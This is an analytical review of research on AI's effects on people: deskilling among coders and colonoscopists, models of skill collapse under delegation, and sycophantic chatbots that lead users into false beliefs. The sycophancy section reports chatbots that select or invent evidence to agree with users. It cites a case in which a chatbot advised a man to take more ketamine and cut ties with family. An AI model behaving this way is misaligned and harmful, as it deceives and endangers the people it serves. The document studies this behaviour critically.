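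AI can also speed up learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The learners still had to solve the problems themselves, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests that skill development depends on this. Its participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again, and their skill developed less where AI help replaced their own reasoning. But participants chose when to ask for help, so those who were struggling anyway may have asked more.

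*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It looks in their practice records for a pattern it associates with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for the main international student competitions. This is evidence of slower growth rather than skill loss. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so a user's results there may partly reflect the AI system's skill.

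### Experienced doctors

A test of forgetting needs people who already have the skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

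*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence that clinicians lose skill other than the Polish colonoscopy study. But that study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, and AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier.

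The procedures with AI offer a partial check. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. The later rate for all procedures, with and without AI, was 24.0%. A change in the patients could lower the rates both with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill that the AI system only partly offset.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost motivation and focus rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this happens to people who get used to AI and then work without it. The analyst might likewise read claims less carefully when the assistant is down. Such a lapse could disappear within days, whereas in the models skill returns only through practice.

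Norwegian researchers did take the AI system away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

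| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found polyps less often. The Polish ratio was 0.69, outside both Norwegian intervals, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues propose that skill declines while AI is in use and returns after the AI is removed. For the experienced doctors, the average procedure in the last phase came about four months after the average procedure with AI, so they had time to regain any lost skill. But they had no unaided procedures during the AI phase, so it is unknown whether their skill had declined. They also had no measurable benefit from the AI system, and may have ignored it.

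Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

### One parameter for each data point

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, makes much stronger claims than these studies do. It says that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, and that the loss is practically irreversible. Its model tracks a person's capability $H$ and delegation $D$, both from 0 to 1, while the AI system's capability $K$ stays fixed:

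$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}.$$

In the first equation, people gain skill through practice at rate $\alpha$ and lose it through forgetting at rate $\beta$. The constant $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI system is more capable than they are and when the average delegation in the population, $\bar{D}$, is higher. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, there are two stable outcomes with a saddle between them, as long as $K$ is below 1.

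Park, Kim and Han estimate the forgetting rate in four domains. Each time, they take one reported decline and one length of exposure $t$, and compute

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{t}.$$

| Domain | Decline | Exposure | Fitted rate | What the decline is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Gap to students who never had GPT-4 |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate |
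| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | Inferred from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | Share of pilots who failed a task |

With one parameter and one data point, the formula can reproduce any decline exactly, so its match with the data is not evidence for the model. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that these fits have zero degrees of freedom, and argue that the same equations suit four very different settings. But this formula would fit any setting with a decline. It also omits the practice term, so fitting it tests only a small part of those equations.

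Only the colonoscopy figure comes from measuring an established skill before and after AI. The mathematics figure mostly measures missed progress. The 30% is a guess, because it is based on a correlation, which shows how closely two things move together but not how far either has moved. The pilots' figure needs even more care because it is based on a failure rate. Park, Kim and Han report that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, and attribute this to Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), a study of what pilots think about while they use automation. They treat the failure rate as a 38% fall in the average pilot's capability, because nearly all the pilots had once been able to pass. But if most pilots had been only slightly above the pass mark, a small decline could have made 38% of them fail. Park, Kim and Han also report that the pilots' motor skills held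 up well, so a single forgetting rate for "flying" would hide the most useful finding, which is that some skills last better than others.

They say the rates differ by a factor of about 25 because some skills fade faster than others, but that factor comes from dividing a rate per session by a rate per month.

### School scores in 15 countries

The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Park, Kim and Han fit the capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit has three parameters and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.946$).

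The fit measures delegation by the share of each country's population that is online. It doesn't use the second equation, because internet use is taken from the data and can't respond to the scores. Two stable outcomes arise only when capability and delegation influence each other, so even a perfect fit couldn't show that they exist. Internet use is also an odd measure of delegation, since it reached 97% in Sweden although pupils there did not delegate 97% of their mathematics to machines. The data end in 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about generative AI.

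The high $R^2$ is weak evidence for the model. Countries differ in their scores far more than any one country changes over time, so a model that starts each country at the right level will explain most of the variation. Two alternatives with simpler equations fit better. Exponential decay with a separate starting level for each country has an $R^2$ of 0.961, and a separate straight line for each country has 0.981. Park, Kim and Han prefer their model because it has the lowest BIC, a score that penalises every extra parameter. Its BIC is 521 with 3 parameters, compared with 547 for exponential decay with 16 and 541 for the straight lines with 30.

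However, their equation needs a starting capability for each country, and they don't report how they chose these values. If the values came from the countries' own scores, the model has 18 parameters rather than 3. The 15 extra parameters would add a penalty of $15 \times \ln 102 \approx 69$, raising the model's BIC to 590 and making it the worst of the three.

Other causes could explain much of the decline. Park, Kim and Han point out that it began before the COVID-19 pandemic, with the average score in OECD countries falling from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. It then fell to 472 by 2022, so 17 of the 28 lost points came in the period that includes the pandemic. They accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

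### Where the threshold comes from

In the equations, the state with full capability and no delegation remains stable until $K$ reaches 1, where it merges with the saddle. The threshold at $K = 0.85$ comes instead from a simulation of 100 people with random variation, run for 200 steps. Average capability at the end was above 0.80 for $K$ below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. Park, Kim and Han define the threshold as the point of steepest decline and attribute it to noise that pushes people across the border between the two basins.

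Noise may not be needed. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. As $K$ rises, the saddle moves towards the high-skill corner and the border moves with it, until this starting state is on the wrong side. Solving the two equations without noise, using the baseline constants ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$), shows when this happens:

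| Starting capability | Starting delegation | Capability collapses when $K$ is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.96 |

These values are not expected to match the simulation exactly, because the simulation also limits the share of tasks that AI can do, a limit missing from the printed equations. But the values do show that the threshold depends on where people start. A figure of 0.85 describes one imagined population, so it can't serve as a general safety limit for AI systems.

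Park, Kim and Han nevertheless compare real AI systems with the threshold. They divide a system's benchmark score by that of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average over four benchmarks. The average is 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models. On the US medical licensing exam alone, GPT-4 had a ratio of 1.00 in March 2023. At $K = 1$ the model has no stable state in which people keep their skill, so if the ratio measured $K$, doctors would have been bound to lose their medical reasoning since then. Park, Kim and Han warn that benchmarks may overstate real competence, and they call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test.

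### How quickly skill returns

"Irreversible" can mean that people stay dependent as long as they are free to delegate. Both models predict this for anyone in the low-skill basin. Park, Kim and Han also make the stronger claim that skill will not return on any practical timescale even if the AI system is taken away.

Their own equation can check this. Without the AI system, $D = 0$ and only the practice term remains:

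$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H).$$

Starting from zero, the time needed to reach a capability of $H$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{H+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-H)}.$$

For $H = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives about $4.6/\alpha$, or 92 time units at the baseline learning rate. Park, Kim and Han give a timescale of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is $100/\alpha$, and say that regaining half of full capability takes about 2,000 units. That is roughly how long regaining *all* of it would take if learning stayed at its initial rate. In the model, learning speeds up as capability grows, so the first tenth takes 50 units and the next four tenths take only 42.

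Elsewhere, the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches the formula for someone who starts at 1% of full capability instead of zero. Relearning from zero capability is impossible only in the strict version of the model, where $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0.

The paper also says that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. At the baseline rates, full delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01. If those 154 units are a decade, capability returns to half its full level in about five years. The rates from the PISA fit imply slow learning. If the time unit is a year, capability takes about 350 years to rise from zero to one half. But these rates also imply slow forgetting, so a decade of full delegation would reduce capability by only 4%.

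Recovery depends on people continuing to practise. If the AI system returns while they are still in the low-skill basin, they start delegating again. For the same reason, modest practice requirements achieve less in the simulations than they seem to. Park, Kim and Han report that making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability when $K = 0.9$, but capability still ends at only 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the requirement. It passes 0.5 only when people do 40% of tasks alone.

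None of the studies of real people has followed the same group through a demonstrated loss of skill and a recovery. The Polish doctors never stopped using AI, and the Norwegian doctors showed no loss. Park, Kim and Han cite the GPT Tutor students as preliminary evidence that people who keep practising recover, but those students did as well as the control group on the test, so they had no loss to recover from.

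### An experiment that could reveal two basins

Suppose that after a year of using AI, half of a company's staff delegate nearly everything and have lost their skill, while the other half rarely delegate and have kept theirs. This split could be a sign of bistability, or the company might just employ two kinds of people. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to choose the starting state.

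The experimenter could track skill as Huang and Vishnoi propose, by having people do randomly chosen tasks without AI. In every period, they would also record which other tasks each person delegates, how good the results are, and how well the AI system does on such tasks by itself. Fitting the model to these data would then show which side of the border each person is on.

The model makes three predictions, and Huang and Vishnoi say that the failure of any of them would count against their explanation. People above the border should delegate more and lose skill, while those below it should delegate less and gain skill. Early reliance should make a difference among people of equal initial skill, and near the border a small early change, such as delayed access or some compulsory practice, should send some people to the other outcome. A better AI system should lower the border.

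The clearest test would be to require a random half of the participants to work mostly alone for the first month, then let everyone choose freely how much to delegate. If there is only one stable outcome, the two halves should gradually become alike again. If there are two, the gap should persist or widen among people who started near the border between them. For a further group, the experimenter would fix how much each person delegates throughout. The model predicts that people in this group will converge even if they start with different skills. If they also split in two, something other than the feedback between skill and delegation must be causing it.

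Such an experiment can't be short. In the worked example with an AI skill of 0.5, someone who started by delegating 30% of their tasks would get 68% of claims right alone at time 2, and someone who started at 20% would get 75%. With 50 test tasks, one person's score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so only a comparison of groups could detect this difference. By time 10 the scores would be 21% and 94%, and the difference would be obvious without statistics. But the unit of time is unknown. It could be a week or a year, and an estimate of it would be one of the experiment's first results. The test tasks also provide practice. If they make up a tenth of all tasks, someone who delegates everything else keeps a skill of about 0.05 (with $\Delta = 2$), which is low enough that the low-skill outcome would still be visible.

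Finally, the experimenter would take the AI system away from everyone and keep testing. In both models, people who have lost nearly all their skill relearn slowly at first and then faster. If people instead regained a fixed share of the skill they still lacked each week, recovery would be fastest at the start. Hospitals could run a version of this experiment by combining the two colonoscopy designs. Doctors would work without AI on some days during the period when they use it, as in Poland, and then for a long period afterwards, as in Norway. The hospitals would also need a group of doctors who never use AI, which neither study had.

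## Can a conversation lead a careful reasoner to a false belief?

Using an AI system can change people's beliefs as well as their abilities. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of such "delusional spiraling". These cases can't show how common the problem is or what causes it, but many people blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

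*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which sycophancy can mislead someone who makes no errors of reasoning. How often this happens in the model depends on what the person knows about the chatbot.

### One round of conversation

A user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that they are, and that she starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

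1. The user states a view. If she is 30% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 30%.
2. The bot samples two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks one fact and reports it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

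An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the view she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up. The *sycophancy rate* $\pi$ is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.

Only the user's beliefs change from round to round. The truth, the reliability of the facts and the sycophancy rate stay fixed. The user's views and the bot's replies influence each other, but the bot doesn't learn, and it aims only to please her in the current round.

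Chandra and colleagues begin with a "naïve" user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. A fact that points to the falsehood is $(3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5$ times as likely if the falsehood is true. Each reply that reports such a fact therefore multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each reply that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. To be 99% confident in the falsehood, she needs odds of 99 to 1. She passes that level when replies pointing to the falsehood outnumber those pointing to the truth by twelve, which gives odds of 130 to 1, compared with 86 to 1 for a lead of eleven.

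### How often the naïve user is misled

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, with several kinds of bot. One kind can make things up, while another is "factual" and can only choose between the two true facts. For comparison, they included a bot that makes things up at random, without regard to the user's views. The probabilities below are calculated directly from the model's rules:

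| Bot | Half of replies sycophantic (or random) | All replies sycophantic (or random) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, can make things up | 31% | 50% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 6% | 15% |
| Makes things up at random | 5% | 23% |

With an impartial bot, the probability is about 0.7%, because a long run of misleading facts can occur by chance.

In the simulations, sycophancy increased the risk significantly even at a rate of 10%, whether or not the bot could make things up. The random bot also tells the user falsehoods, but they don't follow her opinions. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot that makes things up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the feedback adds to the harm done by the false information.

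A fully sycophantic bot that makes things up leads half of its users to the truth and half to the falsehood. About 74% of the time, a user ends up believing the view they stated first.

### When a false belief sustains itself

The factual bot is the more surprising case, since everything it reports is true. Suppose that it is always sycophantic. When the user states the false view, the bot can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so it confirms the falsehood with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. When she states the true view, it reports a fact against her only if it has no other choice, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If $x$ is her confidence in the falsehood, the probability that the next reply points to the falsehood is

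$$0.64x + 0.16(1-x) = 0.16 + 0.48x .$$

This is 0.4 when she is undecided, the same as with an impartial bot. It exceeds one half when $x$ is above $17/24$, about 71%. Below that level, the replies push her towards the truth on average, and above it they push her towards the falsehood. From 50%, two net confirmations take her to 69% and a third takes her to 77%, so a little bad luck early on is enough to move her past 71%.

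If only some replies are sycophantic, the probability becomes

$$\pi(0.16 + 0.48x) + 0.4(1-\pi).$$

Even for a user who is almost certain of the falsehood, this exceeds one half only if $\pi$ is above $5/12$ (about 42%). At lower rates her false belief tends to fade, although her confidence in it can still rise above 99% for a while by chance. When $\pi$ is 50%, the belief sustains itself only if her confidence is above 92%. For a bot that can make things up, the threshold for $\pi$ is $1/6$ (about 17%).

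Based on a study by Fanous and colleagues (2025), Chandra and colleagues estimate that real chatbots have a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70%, which would be above both minimum rates. But the Fanous study also found that models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases after users disagreed. Neither figure measures $\pi$, the rate at which a chatbot selects evidence to please its user, so it is unclear whether $\pi$ is above or below 42% for real chatbots.

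### What the informed user knows

An "informed" user knows that the bot may be sycophantic. She at first treats every sycophancy rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both the rate and the facts after each reply. In simulations with a bot that can make things up, she spiralled much less often than the naïve user. At sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%, however, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. At higher rates her risk declined, because constant agreement is easy to detect.

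The bot that stated only true facts misled the reasoner more often than the bot that made things up, and her risk of being misled kept rising with the sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection among true facts is harder for her to detect than fabrication.

The increases are small because the informed user's picture of the bot is correct apart from her uncertainty about its sycophancy rate. Someone who updates correctly from a correct picture is right at least 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. If a claim is false, her probability of reaching 99% confidence in it is therefore at most $1/99$, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Her risk can be higher than that at one rate only if it is lower at others. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

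Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model and found that at a high sycophancy rate about 45% of naïve users were deluded, but effectively no informed users were. This difference matters for interpreting the "ideal Bayesians" in the original paper's title, because a naïve user updates her beliefs without error but is wrong about where her evidence comes from.

If a user states the false view 100 times to a factual bot that is always sycophantic, about 64 replies will confirm the view and 36 will contradict it. The naïve user counts every reply equally, so her odds on the falsehood grow by a factor of $1.5^{28}$, or about 85,000. A user who knew the bot's rule would give less weight to confirmations, because the bot favors them. She would multiply her odds by only $0.84/0.64 = 1.31$ after each confirmation and divide them by $0.36/0.16 = 2.25$ after each contradiction.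 From the same replies, her odds on the falsehood would shrink by a factor of about 130,000.

Unlike the informed user in the model, a real user who has read a warning about sycophancy doesn't know how the chatbot selects facts, how reliable those facts are, or whether it behaves the same way in every round. According to press accounts, both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery, eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. A vague warning may protect people much less than the informed user's low risk implies, because most of that user's protection in the model comes from knowing how to discount each reply.

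### Which assumptions carry the result

The effect is large only if the user misreads the bot, but its size also depends on several other assumptions. Chandra and colleagues say that their qualitative results don't depend strongly on the parameters, and that a user who starts closer to the truth is at less risk.

The model uses two facts per round, a number chosen for convenience that strongly affects the results. With ten facts, a factual bot could find support for the falsehood 99% of the time, and the minimum sycophancy rate would fall from 42% to 17%, almost the same as for a bot that makes things up. Real chatbots usually have far more than two facts to choose from, so the model probably exaggerates how much a rule against false statements would protect users.

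The mixed evidence has the opposite effect. If each fact pointed to the truth 80% of the time, a factual bot with two facts could offer a convinced believer in the falsehood a supporting fact only 36% of the time. Her belief would then tend to fade at any sycophancy rate. The model's result about the danger of true but selective replies therefore applies best to questions where the evidence is mixed, or where there is so much evidence that the bot can always find an exception.

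The model also gives the user no other source of information. If she came across independent facts of the same quality between replies, each would on average move her towards the truth a fifth as far as one confirmation moves her towards the falsehood. A user who is almost certain of the falsehood needs more than five such facts per reply to outweigh a bot that makes things up and is always sycophantic. If the bot is factual and sycophantic half of the time, one fact for every five replies is enough to cancel its average effect. Withdrawing from family and friends, as Torres did, would remove this protection, which the model already leaves out.

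Other simplifications matter less. If the user always stated whichever view she found more likely, a fully sycophantic factual bot would begin to sustain the falsehood at 50% confidence instead of 71%, but the minimum rate of 42% wouldn't change. Fixing the conversation at 100 rounds excludes people who get bored or suspicious and leave, although a user could reach 99% in as few as twelve rounds. Using one question with two answers keeps the calculation simple, but the model can't represent a belief that grows more elaborate during the conversation, as many of the reported delusions did.

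### Objections and extensions

Later papers mostly extend the model rather than dispute its results. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier work explained the transition to delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies. They replace rounds with continuous time and track $L$, the logarithm of the user's odds on the falsehood. If she has no prior leaning, their equation is

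$$\frac{dL}{dt} = aL - 2r\sinh L - k\mu .$$

The first term is the feedback, whose strength $a$ is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her liking for flattery, so the feedback disappears if either is zero. The second term pulls her back to indecision, and the third is the effect of evidence, with $\mu$ for its authenticity and $k$ for the weight she gives it. Without evidence, there is one stable state, at 50% confidence, as long as $a$ is below $2r$. When $a$ is above $2r$, indecision becomes unstable, and there are two stable states, one on each side of it. With $a = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, the user settles at 90% confidence in either the truth or the falsehood. At these values, genuine evidence with a strength $k\mu$ above 0.90 removes the false state.

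This escape route fails if the bot selects evidence to suit the user, because $\mu$ then varies with her belief and the evidence strengthens the feedback instead of opposing it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sources independently. They also suggest starting several separate conversations from a position of doubt, each with a slightly different leaning. If the bot provides conflicting evidence across them, it may be sycophantic.

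The two models differ in what happens when the conversation stops. In the equation above, setting $a$ to zero returns the user to indecision without any new evidence, whereas a Bayesian user keeps her false belief until something contradicts it. Ghosh and colleagues choose their constants for illustration, while *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how user and chatbot influence each other in real delusional chats.

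*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) raises a different objection, that earlier models leave out every influence on the user except the chatbot. It adds a social network in which a few well-connected "teachers" know about the problem.

Konigsberg adds a third person, who talks to the user after she has talked to the bot and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. In his simulations, informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naïve ones. But he measures distortion by comparing the third person's belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. An informed user who has rightly learned nothing from a sycophantic bot, and is still undecided, has less truth to pass on, so she counts as a source of distortion. Some of the measured distortion may therefore be missing knowledge rather than false belief.

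### More certainty without more truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a milder kind of sycophancy. Their user states a hypothesis $h^*$, drawn at random according to her present beliefs $p(h)$. The chatbot then gives her an example $d$ of the kind she would see if $h^*$ were true. She takes the example for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get, her new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

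$$\sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = p(h).$$

The denominator is how likely she thought the example was, and the last sum is how likely it really was. They are equal and cancel, so on average her belief doesn't change.

With the numbers from the vaccine example, a user who is 60% confident of the falsehood has a 52% chance of rising to 69% and a 48% chance of falling to 50%, so her confidence stays at 60% on average. But as the examples add up, each user grows more certain of either the falsehood or the truth. A user's chance of ending up certain of the falsehood therefore equals her initial confidence in it. With honest evidence, that chance would be zero in the long run.

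Chandra and colleagues' fully sycophantic bot has a stronger effect because it confirms the user's stated view every time, which pushes users further in the direction they already lean. If the bot can make things up, a user who starts at 60% confidence in the falsehood ends up believing it 74% of the time, and one who starts at 40% ends up believing it 26% of the time.

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Most of what they saw depended on its instructions:

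| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

As the theory predicts, people who saw only confirming sequences clearly became more confident, even when they were wrong. The results for discovery are less clear. Comparing confirming with contradicting sequences was the most direct test of whether confirmation prevents discovery, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.143$). People who used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who used the contradicting one by a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$), and much worse than those who saw random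 sequences.

Batista and Griffiths also report that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. For discovery, however, they counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. This margin is wide, given that the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate is only 5.9%, and even the contradicting chatbot's rate falls within it.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if the same 16.1% gave no final rule and none of them would have found the correct one, the random group's success rate would still be about 25%, so dropout is unlikely to explain its advantage. A more serious limitation is that each participant saw only two new sequences, in a puzzle with nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long conversation can create a firm belief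 about someone's own life.

Extra confidence is sometimes justified. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with an ordinary version of a chatbot made people more certain on tasks with a correct answer, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but also reduced their errors by 0.12. A more sycophantic version raised certainty by 0.17 and reduced errors by between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on the analysis, though the smaller estimate was not statistically significant. On subjective tasks, the more sycophantic version increased certainty significantly more than the ordinary one.

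### Biased systems that don't flatter

An AI system can also shift people's judgement without adjusting to their opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

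The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When a system can't tell which faces are sadder, it matches the training answers most often by always picking the more common answer. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, the network did not amplify it.

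Another 50 people then did the task with the biased network. On each trial, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of trials, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same array, so they weren't just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

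Both the answers and their apparent source contributed to the increase in people's bias. When people thought the network's answers came from a human, their bias rose less, to 55.3%. When they thought human answers came from an AI system, their bias rose to 54.6%.

In another task, people estimated the percentage of moving dots that went from left to right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points relative to their baseline. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. In longer follow-up sessions with just one algorithm, the accurate one improved people's judgement by 3.6 points. The improvement grew over time, as did people's bias with the biased algorithm. People therefore learn from repeated exposure to an AI system, and whether this improves their judgement or misleads them depends on the system's quality.

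People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. Someone who makes this mistake would have little reason to start discounting the biased algorithm's answers.

Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing such images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

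Glickman and Sharot describe these results as a feedback loop, but they tested its links one at a time. One group of people trained the network, which then influenced a different group. Nobody retrained it on the second group's more biased answers, and within each session the influence ran only from the AI system to the person. The experiments therefore can't show whether bias would keep growing over repeated cycles, which would have to happen for beliefs to become locked in across a population. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the changes last once people stop seeing the AI system's answers.

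## How are coupling and drift measured in records of interaction?

Glickman and Sharot chose what each group saw, so they could test whether an AI system changed people's judgement. An investigator working from a chat log has no such control, and has to infer from what the person and the chatbot wrote, and in what order, whether either influenced the other.

In a model, coupling is a number in the equations, like the $b$ that links the analyst's reliance to the assistant's tailoring. In data, researchers usually estimate how much better they can predict one party's behaviour when they also know what the other did. This estimate can be near zero even when coupling is strong, and it can be clearly positive when neither party influences the other.

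### Coupling that an experimenter sets

Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009), in *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, built the coupling into a machine. Ten people moved their right index finger rhythmically while watching an animated hand on a screen, and tried to move in the same direction as the hand at the same time ("in-phase"). The hand followed a version of the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation, a model of rhythmic movement from 1985:

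$$\ddot{x} + (\alpha\dot{x}^2 + \beta x^2 - \gamma)\,\dot{x} + \omega^2 x = \big[A + B(x-\mu y)^2\big](\dot{x} - \mu\dot{y}).$$

Here $x$ is the position of the virtual finger and $y$ is the position of the person's finger. One dot means velocity, and two dots mean acceleration. The left side keeps the virtual finger swinging at its own pace. The right side is the coupling, and if $A$ and $B$ are set to zero, the virtual finger moves like a metronome, unaffected by the person. Kelso and colleagues gave $\mu$ a negative value, which reverses the person's movement before it enters the equation, so the virtual finger tended to move in the opposite direction to the person's ("anti-phase"), against what the person was trying to do.

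They also switched off each direction of coupling in turn. At the slower of two speeds, the trials turned out like this:

| Condition | Stable | Switching | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the hand, hand doesn't respond | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Two-way coupling | 42.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Hand responds, screen is off | 0% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the machine responded to the person, so its response must have caused most of the drop in stable trials from 75% to 42.5%. At the faster speed, only 2.5% of trials were stable in each condition, and coupling made much less difference.

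Two-way coupling also made the virtual finger's movements shrink and become hard to follow when people stayed in-phase for long. Without being asked, some people briefly switched to anti-phase, which restored the movements, and others made their own movements smaller. A few later said the machine was "messing" with them.

Kelso and colleagues chose how strongly the machine responded to the person, but even in this experiment they had to learn from the data how strongly the person responded to the machine.

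### Coupling as better prediction

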